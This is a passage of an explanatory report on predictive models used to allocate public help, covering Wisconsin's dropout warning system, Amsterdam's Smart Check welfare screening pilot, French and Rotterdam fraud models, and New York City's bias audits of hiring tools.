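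The effect of a false alarm depends on how the school responds. An unnecessary hour of tutoring does little harm, but middle schools in Racine once used DEWS to choose pupils for a programme that sent disruptive children to a separate classroom. One superintendent said the state "just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out'". In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), two Black high school students, Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, objected to the use of race and to the label itself. Newton thought the label would discourage pupils who were already struggling.

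A spokesperson for the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction replied that the analysis was not racist but "math that reflects our systems", and that the department needed tools like DEWS because the education system was systemically racist. Six months later the department told districts that it was pausing its early warning systems, and it withdrew the scores on October 12, 2023. In August 2026 it was still evaluating their future and telling districts to rely on local data.

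The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *New, certified student data available on DPI's WISEdash Public Portal* reports that 92% of pupils graduated on time in 2024–25, the highest rate since the current measure began in 2009–10. Most of those pupils started high school in 2021, when counsellors still had DEWS scores, so the rate is not evidence that schools manage equally well without DEWS.

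### Did a red label help?

Pupils with red labels graduated less often than pupils with green ones, but they were at higher risk before anyone labelled them. Perdomo and colleagues estimated the label's effect with a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a cutoff. A pupil whose score plus margin came to 78.4 got a red label and a pupil at 78.6 got a yellow label, although the two were otherwise very similar.

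The analyst keeps only the pupils near the cutoff, fits one straight line to the graduation rates below it and another to those above it, and measures the gap between the lines at the cutoff. The lines are necessary because graduation rates rise with the score regardless of the label. If, at the cutoff, the line for yellow labels is at 82% and the line for red labels is at 87%, the estimated effect of the red label is five percentage points.

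Comparing pupils just above and just below the cutoff works only if nobody can push pupils across it and nothing else changes there. Perdomo and colleagues found no unusual cluster of scores on either side, and the pupils on each side were similar in attendance, race and family income.

Among 1,888 pupils within one point of the cutoff, a red label instead of a yellow one raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 11.6. A yellow label instead of a green one raised it by an estimated 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1. The estimate for red labels fell to 2.4 points when Perdomo and colleagues doubled the width of the window, and rose to 5.7 when they halved it. All four intervals included zero.

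The Markup summarised this as "no effect", which is stronger than the evidence supports. The interval includes zero, but also effects large enough to justify state funding. Five points is about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The estimate also applies only to pupils near the cutoff, most of whom graduate anyway, so the effect on pupils with the lowest scores is unknown.

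Experiments elsewhere are not much more encouraging. Perdomo and colleagues cite a trial in 73 Midwestern schools, about half of which were randomly assigned to adopt an early warning system. After a year, the schools with the system had slightly less chronic absence but no improvement in suspensions or low grades.

### More accurate scores, lower priority

DEWS scores were too pessimistic for nearly all pupils, but more so for white pupils. Among pupils whose actual graduation rate was 80%, white pupils had scores of about 35, roughly 45 points too low, while non-white pupils had scores of about 60, roughly 20 points too low.

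A counsellor who started with the lowest scores would see the white pupils first, although both groups were equally likely to graduate. The order would have been right if every score had been 30 points too low, but the error differed between groups. Perdomo and colleagues found the same pattern across the whole range of scores. Pupils with disabilities and pupils from low-income families also ranked too low compared with others at equal risk. Checking how well DEWS ordered pupils within each group would not reveal this problem, since the mistake is in the order between groups.

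The Markup objects that DEWS gave a red label to too many Black and Hispanic pupils who would graduate, while Perdomo and colleagues have the opposite concern, that non-white pupils got too little priority for their level of risk. The low priority is the more serious fault if the label mostly brings help, and the false alarms are more serious if it mostly brings stigma. Perdomo and colleagues could not tell whether DEWS widened the existing gaps in graduation.

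### Choosing schools instead of pupils

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed individual scores. They trained two new models on about 160,000 pupils and tested them on another 40,000. One model used all the features, and the other used only facts about the school and district, such as average test scores, the share of pupils with a suspension, local incomes and spending per pupil. The next table compares the 11% of pupils each model rated most at risk, the same share that DEWS labelled red.

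| | All features | School and district only |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated on time | 61% | 68% |
| Male | 63% | 52.5% |
| Attendance rate | 88% | 91% |
| Test scores, standard deviations below average | 1.1 | 0.7 |

The full model's squared error is about 10% lower than the school-only model's, a skill of 0.10. Perdomo and colleagues argue that this greater accuracy makes no difference to how many pupils graduate. If extra help raises a pupil's chance of graduating by five percentage points, helping 1,000 pupils selected by either model produces 50 more graduates. Only pupils whose chance is already above 95% would gain less, and the full model's estimates were no higher than 85% for any pupil selected by the school-only model.

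A less accurate rule can do as much good as a more accurate one. Suppose a district has 1,000 pupils and 100 places in a tutoring programme that raises any pupil's chance of graduating by five percentage points, up to a maximum of 100%.

| | Pupils | Chance of graduating |
|---|---|---|
| Poor school, often absent | 100 | 60% |
| Poor school, rarely absent | 100 | 75% |
| Other schools, often absent | 50 | 90% |
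| Other schools, rarely absent | 750 | 99% |

| Rule for filling 100 places | Would not graduate without help | Extra graduates |
|---|---|---|
| School and absence | 40 | 5 |
| School only, then at random | 32.5 | 5 |
| Lottery among all pupils | 7.75 | 2 |

Selecting pupils by absence as well as school reaches more of those who would otherwise fail to graduate, but no more pupils graduate than with selection by school alone. The lottery does worse because three quarters of its places go to pupils who would gain almost nothing.

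### What the argument assumes

The result depends on the assumption that help raises every pupil's chance of graduating by the same number of points. If tutoring instead prevented one in eight failures, the individual scores would be worth having. In the example, the rule that uses absence would still produce five extra graduates, but the school-only rule would produce about four. With the rates from Wisconsin, helping 1,000 pupils would produce about 49 extra graduates under the full model and 40 under the school-only model.

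Perdomo and colleagues suggest that pupils in the school-only group may instead respond better to help, because they have better attendance and test scores and are closer to graduating. The regression discontinuity estimate covers only pupils near one cutoff, so it cannot settle this.

The argument also relies on segregation. Wisconsin's poorer pupils are concentrated in a few urban districts, and pupils in the same school tend to have similar predicted chances of graduating. The state has more than 500 high schools, and five of them account for 10% of its dropouts. In those five, more than two thirds of pupils are Black or Hispanic, and over 90% qualify for free or reduced-price lunch. School averages therefore already give much of the information that a pupil's own race and family income would.

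Some pupils would lose out under a school-only rule. About 10% of the test pupils were outside its high-risk group even though the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. That is nearly as many as the rule selects. Perdomo and colleagues argue that these pupils attend better-funded schools, where staff have more time for them. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

A school-only rule also can't help a counsellor choose among pupils in the same school, since they would all have the same score. It is better suited to a state deciding which schools should get money or school-wide improvements such as smaller classes. For counsellors, attendance may be a better baseline. Adding attendance alone to the school-only model reduced its squared error by 4%, almost half the reduction from adding every individual feature.

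Group data may also be easier to defend legally. In *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, García Mathewson quotes lawyers who doubt that Wisconsin could justify using a pupil's race. American civil rights law allows a government to use race only if the use is "narrowly tailored" to a compelling purpose. Preventing dropout may qualify, but the state would need evidence that the system prevents dropout. An equally effective rule that ignores the pupil's own race would make using race even harder to defend. The school-only model, however, still includes the racial make-up of schools and districts.

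### When individual prediction is worth its cost

*Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2024) extends the Wisconsin argument to any population divided into units, such as schools, hospitals or neighbourhoods. In the paper's model, individual predictions do better than unit averages only when inequality between units is low and the budget is large. This result holds for a wide range of prediction costs, and when help benefits some people more than others.

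Suppose 40% of the 200 pupils at one school won't graduate, compared with 5% at each of nine other schools. A programme with 100 places can fill them all at the first school, and about 40 will go to pupils who would otherwise not graduate. With 1,000 places, at least 800 have to go to the other schools. Individual scores are more useful there because the school averages give no reason to choose one pupil over another.

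Spending on better predictions also competes with spending on more places. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compares the two with a prediction-access ratio, which is the gain from a small increase in places divided by the gain from a small improvement in prediction. When the benefit of help varies between people along a bell curve and places are scarce, the ratio is approximately:

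prediction-access ratio = √(share of variance explained) ÷ share of people served

Suppose a model explains 4% of the variation in benefit, so the correlation between predicted and actual benefit is 0.2, and the programme serves 5% of people. Dividing 0.2 by 0.05 gives a ratio of 4, which means that serving another 1% of people does about four times as much good as raising the correlation by 0.01. The programme should add those places unless they cost more than four times as much as that improvement in prediction. The ratio is usually higher for yes-or-no outcomes.

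Perdomo limits this result to cases where the planner knows the costs and most people would benefit from what the programme offers. Tutoring probably qualifies, but Racine's separate classrooms may not, because expanding a harmful programme would harm more people. The formula also assumes that the model predicts who will benefit, while DEWS predicted who was at risk.

Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, study a different goal, finding as many of the people in greatest need as possible. They conclude that prediction is a "first and last-mile effort", meaning that small improvements matter most when a model explains almost none of the variation or almost all of it. In between, where most real systems are, extra capacity usually finds more people than an equal increase in R². They treat false positives as harmless when they measure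 success.

A model predicting how long each jobseeker would stay unemployed had an R² of 0.15 when tested on records of 274,515 German jobseekers. About 15% of periods of unemployment lasted more than a year. Using the model, an employment office that could screen 10% of jobseekers would find 28% of these long-term cases, and one that could screen 25% would find 56%. To find three quarters of them, an office would have to screen about 40%.

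Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also compared the model with a decision tree only four levels deep, which fits on one sheet of paper. The tree found 1% to 8% fewer of the people in greatest need, depending on capacity. The researchers then calculated how many more people an office using the tree would have to screen to make up the difference. An organisation can use the same method to convert a complex model's advantage over a baseline into staff time and compare the costs.

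Waiting for better data can also make a ranking of people by risk worse, even as the prediction for each person improves. Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions*, model a planner who learns more about each person over time while some people drop out. Those at highest risk tend to leave first, and the people who remain are harder to rank. The ranking is especially likely to get worse when risks are very unequal. School averages avoid this wait because they are available when a child first enrols, years before DEWS produced a score.

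### Less segregated places and existing rules

Other places are less segregated than Wisconsin, so the findings may not apply to them. Where every school has a mixture of pupils at high and low risk, a school average is a poor guide to any one pupil's risk, and in theory individual scores are the better choice if the budget is large enough. Perdomo and colleagues think that their findings may hold in similar states, such as Minnesota or Illinois, but caution against applying them to places like New York City. Another state could check whether they apply by fitting the same two models to its own records.

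A different objection concerns the choice of baseline. Johnson and Zhang (2022), in *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?*, point out that agencies mostly distribute help by categorical rules, not by caseworkers' judgement or statistical models. Officials choose which attributes count, divide measures such as income into bands, and decide which bands get priority. They studied waiting lists for housing vouchers and formulas for school funding. Johnson and Zhang argue that researchers have neglected the drawbacks of such rules, and that predictive models could narrow inequalities that the rules leave in place.

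A school-only rule could have some of the same faults. Someone has to decide which school statistics count, and a hard cutoff would exclude a struggling pupil whose school falls just above the cutoff. Perdomo and colleagues compared two statistical models with each other but not with the formulas that already distribute money among Wisconsin's schools, so their results don't show how much either model would improve on those formulas.

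## Amsterdam's welfare checks: a model against the caseworkers it replaced

Few agencies measure how well their staff make decisions before handing those decisions to a model. Amsterdam did so before letting a model called Smart Check screen live applications for welfare benefits, and found that the caseworkers and the model made unfair mistakes about different people. The city could no longer compare the two during the live pilot, because the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening.

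Much of the evidence comes from Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that requested the city's files in January 2023. The city immediately handed over its code and documents, but data protection law prevented it from sharing applicants' records. The journalists therefore wrote tests, and city officials ran them on the real data and returned only totals for each group. The officials could not fully reproduce their own earlier results, so small differences between the figures deserve little weight.

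### How Smart Check worked

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read each application for welfare and refer suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) reports that more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong.

The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and outperform its caseworkers. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main purpose was to keep people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much has to pay it back.

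Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that learns a separate curve for each variable and adds up the results. Staff could therefore see how much each variable contributed to a score. The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, but not sex, nationality or age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", and set the threshold at 0.56.

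*Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in a public register of algorithms, describes three steps that followed a flag. One enforcement officer checked whether the flag was justified, a second investigated the application, and an employee from another department made the decision, so a flag did not lead to automatic rejection.

### Four measures of the same model

Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version of the model. The last column divides the non-Dutch figure by the Dutch one.

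| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% | 1.53 |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% | 1.70 |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% | 0.84 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% | 1.29 |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the false positive rate, because it was 70% more likely to flag those with nothing to investigate than Dutch applicants in the same position. But a larger share of its flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, so it was harder on them by the false discovery rate.

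As with COMPAS, the two measures conflict because the groups have different base rates. Dividing the wrongly flagged share of each group by its false positive rate gives the share that was not investigation-worthy, which is 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch applicants. The base rates are therefore 47% and 60%. This difference accounts for almost the whole gap in false positive rates, because the rate for non-Dutch applicants would still have been 43% if the model's precision and miss rate had been the same for them as for Dutch applicants.

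The lower false discovery rate for non-Dutch applicants is also less favourable than it looks, because the model improved less on random selection for them than for Dutch applicants. Its flags on non-Dutch applicants were right 67% of the time, seven percentage points more than the 60% that random selection would have achieved. For Dutch applicants, its flags were right 60% of the time, 13 points more than the 47% expected from random selection.

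The city chose to equalise the last measure in the table, the share of the whole group that is wrongly flagged. Officials wanted to spread the burden of unwarranted investigations evenly. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it reflected the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

Their measure is more practical because it requires outcomes only for the people flagged. The false positive rate also requires knowing how many unflagged people had sound applications, which an office doesn't learn unless it investigates them.

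The drawback is that a high base rate can hide unfairness. If 90% of a group had faulty applications and a model flagged the entire group, only 10% of the group would count as wrongly flagged, even though everyone with a sound application would face an investigation. The ratio in the table is therefore 1.29 on the city's measure but 1.70 on the false positive rate. The two measures are almost identical when few applications are faulty.

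### The caseworkers' mistakes

Before the pilot, the city ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Guo and colleagues add that it was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

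The caseworkers had the opposite tendencies. They were more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and Dutch nationals than others. According to Lighthouse Reports, the first model was more biased against vulnerable groups overall than the caseworkers. So the city could not defend the model by arguing that people are biased too, at least until it reduced the model's disparities.

### Reweighting the training data

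The city tried to do this by reweighting, which makes some training examples count more than others. It gave more weight to investigation-worthy files from applicants with a Western nationality and to problem-free files from applicants with a non-Western one. It gave less weight to the other two kinds of file.

Suppose each group has 1,000 files, and the aim is for both groups to have the same share of files worth investigating. The weights could be as follows.

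| | Files | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 450 | 1.17 | 525 |
| Western, sound | 550 | 0.86 | 475 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 600 | 0.88 | 525 |
| Non-Western, sound | 400 | 1.19 | 475 |

In the weighted data, nationality no longer predicts the label. So a feature that is merely more common among non-Western applicants, such as having several registered addresses, adds less to the score. The model still doesn't need an applicant's nationality to score a new application, because the weights are used only in training.

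Reweighting had the effect the city wanted: the model now wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants, and it looked fairer than the caseworkers. It was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers in internal tests, and the city told the public in the register entry that the model assessed applications better than staff.

The correction also substantially widened the gap in false discovery rates, as expected from the conflict between fairness measures. The city had corrected only for nationality, and the difference between men and women remained. Lighthouse Reports found in its own analysis that the model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than people without children, and that reweighting widened this gap too. The city later confirmed that it had not included parental status in its bias tests.

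Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials that equalising the results for migrants as a whole would not guarantee fair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular postcodes. An assessor can test some of these combinations, but each further split leaves fewer people in every group, so the results soon become too uncertain to use.

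### The 2023 pilot

Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 live applications over about three months in mid-2023. It was supposed to flag fewer people than the caseworkers had, but it flagged more, and the share of correct flags barely changed. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The bias by nationality had also reversed, and Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged. The table shows which groups were worse off at each stage.

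| | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

Rutger Groot Wassink, who ran social affairs for the city, told the council in November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

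Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* concludes that Smart Check was no more effective than the caseworkers. That is fair judged by the city's own aims, but it may underrate how well Smart Check ranked applications. A method that flags more people with the same precision finds more faulty applications. Precision usually falls further down a ranking, so Smart Check might have been more precise than the caseworkers if it had flagged only as many people as they did. The city could have checked this by counting the results for only the highest-scoring applications. Lighthouse Reports also thinks that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

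The new biases are harder to explain. Some of the difference could be chance, depending on how many people the percentages represent. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 40 men and 49 women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in three. With 200 men and 244 women, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The reweighting may also have overcorrected, or the people who applied that summer may have differed from earlier applicants. Enforcement officers may also have confirmed flags more readily for some groups than for others, which would affect the measured errors of any screening method.

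### Training on suspicious files

Smart Check learned only from applications that staff had investigated. More than half of them were investigation-worthy, while in ordinary work the caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such files will usually overestimate the risk of an ordinary application. If faulty and sound applications each look the same in both settings, the correction is:

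odds in use = odds in training × (base odds in use ÷ base odds in training)

Odds are a probability divided by one minus that probability, so a score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 ÷ 0.44, or 1.27. If half of the training files were investigation-worthy, the base odds in training were 1. If the true share in use is 7%, the base odds in use are 0.07 ÷ 0.93, or 0.075. The corrected odds are then 1.27 × 0.075, or about 0.096, so an applicant at the threshold would have about a 9% chance of needing an investigation. The score would have to reach 0.93 for that chance to be 50%.

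This calculation shows the direction of the error better than its size, because the 7% is the share of applications that caseworkers flagged, and the true share of faulty ones is unknown. The sound applications in the training data were also unusual, because each had looked suspicious enough for someone to investigate. The data included none of the ordinary applications that caseworkers had passed, though these would make up most of the applications the model scored in use. Investigating a random sample of applications would have supplied them, but it would have meant bothering some people without any particular reason to suspect them.

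The labels were another weakness, because the city admitted that deciding what counted as investigation-worthy was open to subjective interpretation. If 47% of applications from each group really were investigation-worthy, but staff wrongly gave this label to about a quarter of the sound applications from non-Dutch people, the recorded base rate for non-Dutch applicants would be 60%, as in the city's data. Bias in the labels could explain the entire difference in base rates, and with it most of the gap in false positive rates. A test that uses the same labels cannot detect this bias.

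### A pilot with the caseworkers still in it

Accounts differ on what the caseworkers did during the pilot. Guo and colleagues write that a person reviewed each application at the same time as the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could not compare the two. The register entry suggests how both could be true, since officers checked the applications the model had flagged and other staff could still refer the rest. But an officer who knows the model has flagged an application is reviewing the model's decision, not making an independent one.

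The city could therefore compare the pilot only with the caseworkers' earlier record, which covered different applicants. It could not tell whether caseworkers would have wrongly flagged more or fewer women that summer than the pilot did.

In a parallel pilot, a caseworker and the model would each assess every application without access to the other's answer. Investigators would then investigate every applicant flagged by either, without knowing the source of the flag. The results for 1,600 applications might look like this.

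| | Flagged | Investigation-worthy |
|---|---|---|
| By both | 60 | 30 |
| By the model only | 100 | 42 |
| By the caseworker only | 52 | 23 |

Here the model flags 160 applications, 45% of them correctly, and the caseworkers flag 112, 47% of them correctly. This would look like the real pilot, with more investigations and about the same precision. But the city would also know that the model's 48 extra flags found 19 more faulty applications and led to 29 more needless investigations. It could compare the model's 112 highest-scoring applications with the caseworkers' 112 flags and count the needless investigations by sex and nationality for each method. Both methods would have judged the same people, so a change in who was applying could not explain the difference.

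A pilot like this investigates more people than either method would alone, 212 in this example. To measure either method's miss rate, investigators would also have to check a random sample of the applications that both had passed.

Randomisation avoids most of the additional investigations. The city could have sent every other application to the model and the rest to caseworkers, much as Dane County's clerk divided cases between judges with and without a risk score. But each method would then have been tested on only 800 people. If about 5% of applicants got a wrong flag, the estimated difference between the two methods' gender gaps would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. A randomised pilot would therefore have had to run for much longer than three months to detect a moderate difference in bias.

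Even a well-designed pilot of this kind would not have tested Smart Check against a formula with only a few variables. A points list based on two or three of Smart Check's own features would have shown whether the city needed the other dozen. Amsterdam once used a simpler tool, the Fraud Scorecard, but it would be a poor standard for fairness because it relied on education, neighbourhood, parenthood and sex.

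### The city and its critics

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, didn't think the results were a reason to abandon Smart Check and wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. Groot Wassink thought he would have struggled to justify continuing with an algorithm that had shown "enormous bias". Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, later said Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

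Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, pointed out that by stopping it, the city chose to go back to caseworkers whose decisions it had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. Both are right that a disparity in the model did not by itself show that the caseworkers were fairer. By mid-2025 the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in its welfare process.

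The city had built the model to reduce investigations and improve fairness, and after the pilot it had no good evidence that the model did either. That was enough reason to stop, even without proof that the model was worse than the caseworkers. The burden of proof reasonably falls on whoever wants to introduce a new system, particularly when testing it can expose people to needless investigations.

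The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, had opposed the project before any results came in. In March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment and argued that screening everyone was "disproportionate" when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. Smart Check looked for errors as well as fraud, so the 3% understates what it might find. The objection still applies, though, because a search for rare cases affects many honest people. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, agreed that the existing process discriminated too and said the council had always thought so.

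De Zwart would prefer an algorithm that finds people who are entitled to benefits but haven't applied. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party member of the city council, recalled discussing whether the money could have gone to staff who contact residents in person. Neither alternative involves predicting who has made an error, so comparing Smart Check with caseworkers can't assess them.

Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) rejects this use of prediction altogether. It argues that governments have no reliable record of who committed fraud, that they use unintentional errors as a substitute, and that beating random selection is a superficial test of effectiveness. Amsterdam's subjective labels support the first point. The third is also sound, since an improvement over random selection doesn't show that the additional investigations help people. But random selection is a demanding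 standard for fairness, because it treats every group alike.

### Rotterdam and France

Amsterdam's failure is well documented largely because the city tested its model and published so much. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its welfare fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. When the journalists tested that model in 2023, they found it biased against women, parents and non-native Dutch speakers, among others. The city eventually suspended it. Algorithm Audit's *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (2023), an advisory report from a Dutch non-profit, judged which of the variables Rotterdam had used from 2017 to 2021 were acceptable. Its committee accepted risk profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions.

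The French family benefits agency, CNAF, likewise confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that CNAF has since recognised the algorithm's discriminatory effects in an internal 2025 study. This is one side's account of the study, because La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, is among the organisations challenging the algorithm before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

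CNAF began using a new model in January 2026. CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) describes it as a logistic regression that predicts which households were overpaid by at least €600 over at least six months. The agency left out sex, nationality, address and data on how people contact it. It kept age and family variables, such as a child's age, where benefit rules give a reason for them.

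Unlike Amsterdam, CNAF built its model from randomly selected files. Its staff check about 6,000 random households every year, and the new model uses 12,000 of these checks. Staff found a large, lasting overpayment in 18% of those 12,000 checks. The training data therefore resemble the population the model scores, although staff could still make biased judgements during the checks.

CNAF can also keep using the random checks as a baseline after the model goes into use. If they find a large overpayment in 18% of households, CNAF can compare that rate with the rate in the checks its model recommends, and make the same comparison among single parents or people with disabilities. It may have to use these comparisons to defend the model. At a meeting in November 2025, a working group of CNAF's ethics committee noted that the Council of Europe has urged agencies since 2017 to abandon targeting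 models. The group took this to mean that an agency should either select people at random or justify targeting very rigorously.

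## Hiring tools in New York City: an audit that compares groups but not methods

Amsterdam chose to compare its model with its caseworkers. New York City requires employers to test the software they use to screen job applicants, but the test only compares groups of applicants with each other. It doesn't compare the software with any other way of choosing whom to interview.

The city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the world's first law to require companies to carry out and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer may not use a hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year.

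### What an audit has to contain

The law applies to "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that uses statistics or machine learning to score, rank or classify candidates. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, narrowed this definition in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. For example, an employer needs an audit if a score counts for 40% of a decision and an interview and a reference count for 30% each, but not if the score counts for 30% and the interview for 40%.

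The auditor must not have helped to build or use the tool and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. Fines start at $500 and rise to $1,500 a day, according to Schwartz & Perry's *Key New York Employment Law Changes*.

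The auditor calculates each group's selection rate if the tool selects people, or its "scoring rate" if the tool gives scores. The scoring rate is the share of the group that scores above the median of all applicants. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. The auditor does this for the two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and the 14 combinations of sex and racial or ethnic category. The summary must also include the number of people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown.

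The rules illustrate the calculation with an invented résumé screener. These are four of its 14 combined groups.

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Asian women | 295 | 135 | 45.8% | 0.88 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

If the tool had selected one more Native American woman, the ratio for that group would have been 0.90. Such small groups give unstable results, so the auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

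In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) want the city to drop this exception because it can exclude the groups that most need protection. Their company sells software for complying with the law. The exception is less harmful than they suggest, since the summary must still give the number of applicants and the selection rate for an excluded group, and readers can calculate the ratio from these. But one year's data from a single employer will rarely show whether a tool is unfair to a group of 17 people, whichever figures the auditor reports.

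The audits cover only sex and race. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, notes that a court has preliminarily certified *Mobley v. Workday*, a nationwide age discrimination case about screening software. An audit that met every requirement of Local Law 144 would contain no evidence about that claim.

### How a lottery would score

The rules set no minimum impact ratio. In their second example, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit", and only 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men. The impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33, and under Local Law 144 the employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool.

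An audit also does not have to show that the tool finds people who can do the job. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to an employer that can interview 400 people, and 300 of each sex would do the job well. The table compares four ways of choosing whom to interview.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Selected people who would do well | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening tool | 220 | 180 | 240 | 0.82 |
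| Checklist of two qualifications | 210 | 190 | 228 | 0.90 |
| Lottery | 200 | 200 | 120 | 1.00 |
| Tool that picks the worst applicants of each sex | 200 | 200 | 0 | 1.00 |

The audit reports only the last column, in which the lottery ties for first place with the tool that picks the worst applicants. An employer reading the audit can't tell that the screening tool finds twice as many good candidates as the lottery, or that a checklist provides most of this gain with a smaller gap between men and women.

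A lottery is sure to do well in the audit only when every group is large. In the culture-fit example, several of the combined groups have just four or eight members. If the employer had drawn the scores at random, at least one of those groups would almost certainly have had an impact ratio below 0.8.

The city's rules allow "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants, and 16% of the audit reports collected for *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) used it. In some cases, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. In others, every group in the test data had exactly the same selection rate. Impact ratios calculated from such data don't measure how the tool treats real applicants.

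Even with real data, the audit covers only one stage of hiring. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino point out that it can show who received a high ranking but not who was offered the job. A tool might pass equal shares of men and women to a recruiter who then interviews mostly men, and the published ratio would still be 1.00.

### Validity and alternatives in employment law

Federal employment law treats a disparity as the start of an inquiry. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, summarises the steps that courts have followed in a disparate-impact case, which is a claim that a practice harms a group even if nobody intended it to:

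1. The worker shows that a specific practice caused a significant statistical disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose.
3. The worker can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

The second step concerns validity. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) says that under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the question for any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law. The third step requires a baseline, because showing that an alternative is less discriminatory requires comparing it with the employer's practice.

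In the example above, the employer could defend the screening tool by saying it finds 240 good candidates, while a lottery would find 120. The worker could answer that the checklist finds 228 and selects more women. They would then disagree about whether 12 more good candidates justify the tool's wider gap between men and women. A Local Law 144 audit would not show how many more good candidates the tool finds than the checklist, or how much wider its gap is.

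In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel published an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. Knappenberger reports that under the opinion, selection procedures would be presumed to be related to the job, and employers would be liable only for irrational or arbitrary ones. The worker's alternative would also have to be equally effective. Then the employer in the example would hardly need to prove that its tool works, and the checklist would probably fail as an alternative because it finds 12 fewer good candidates.

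Former leaders of the EEOC have rejected the opinion. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, they argue that years of Supreme Court decisions support the older approach, and that the department relied heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

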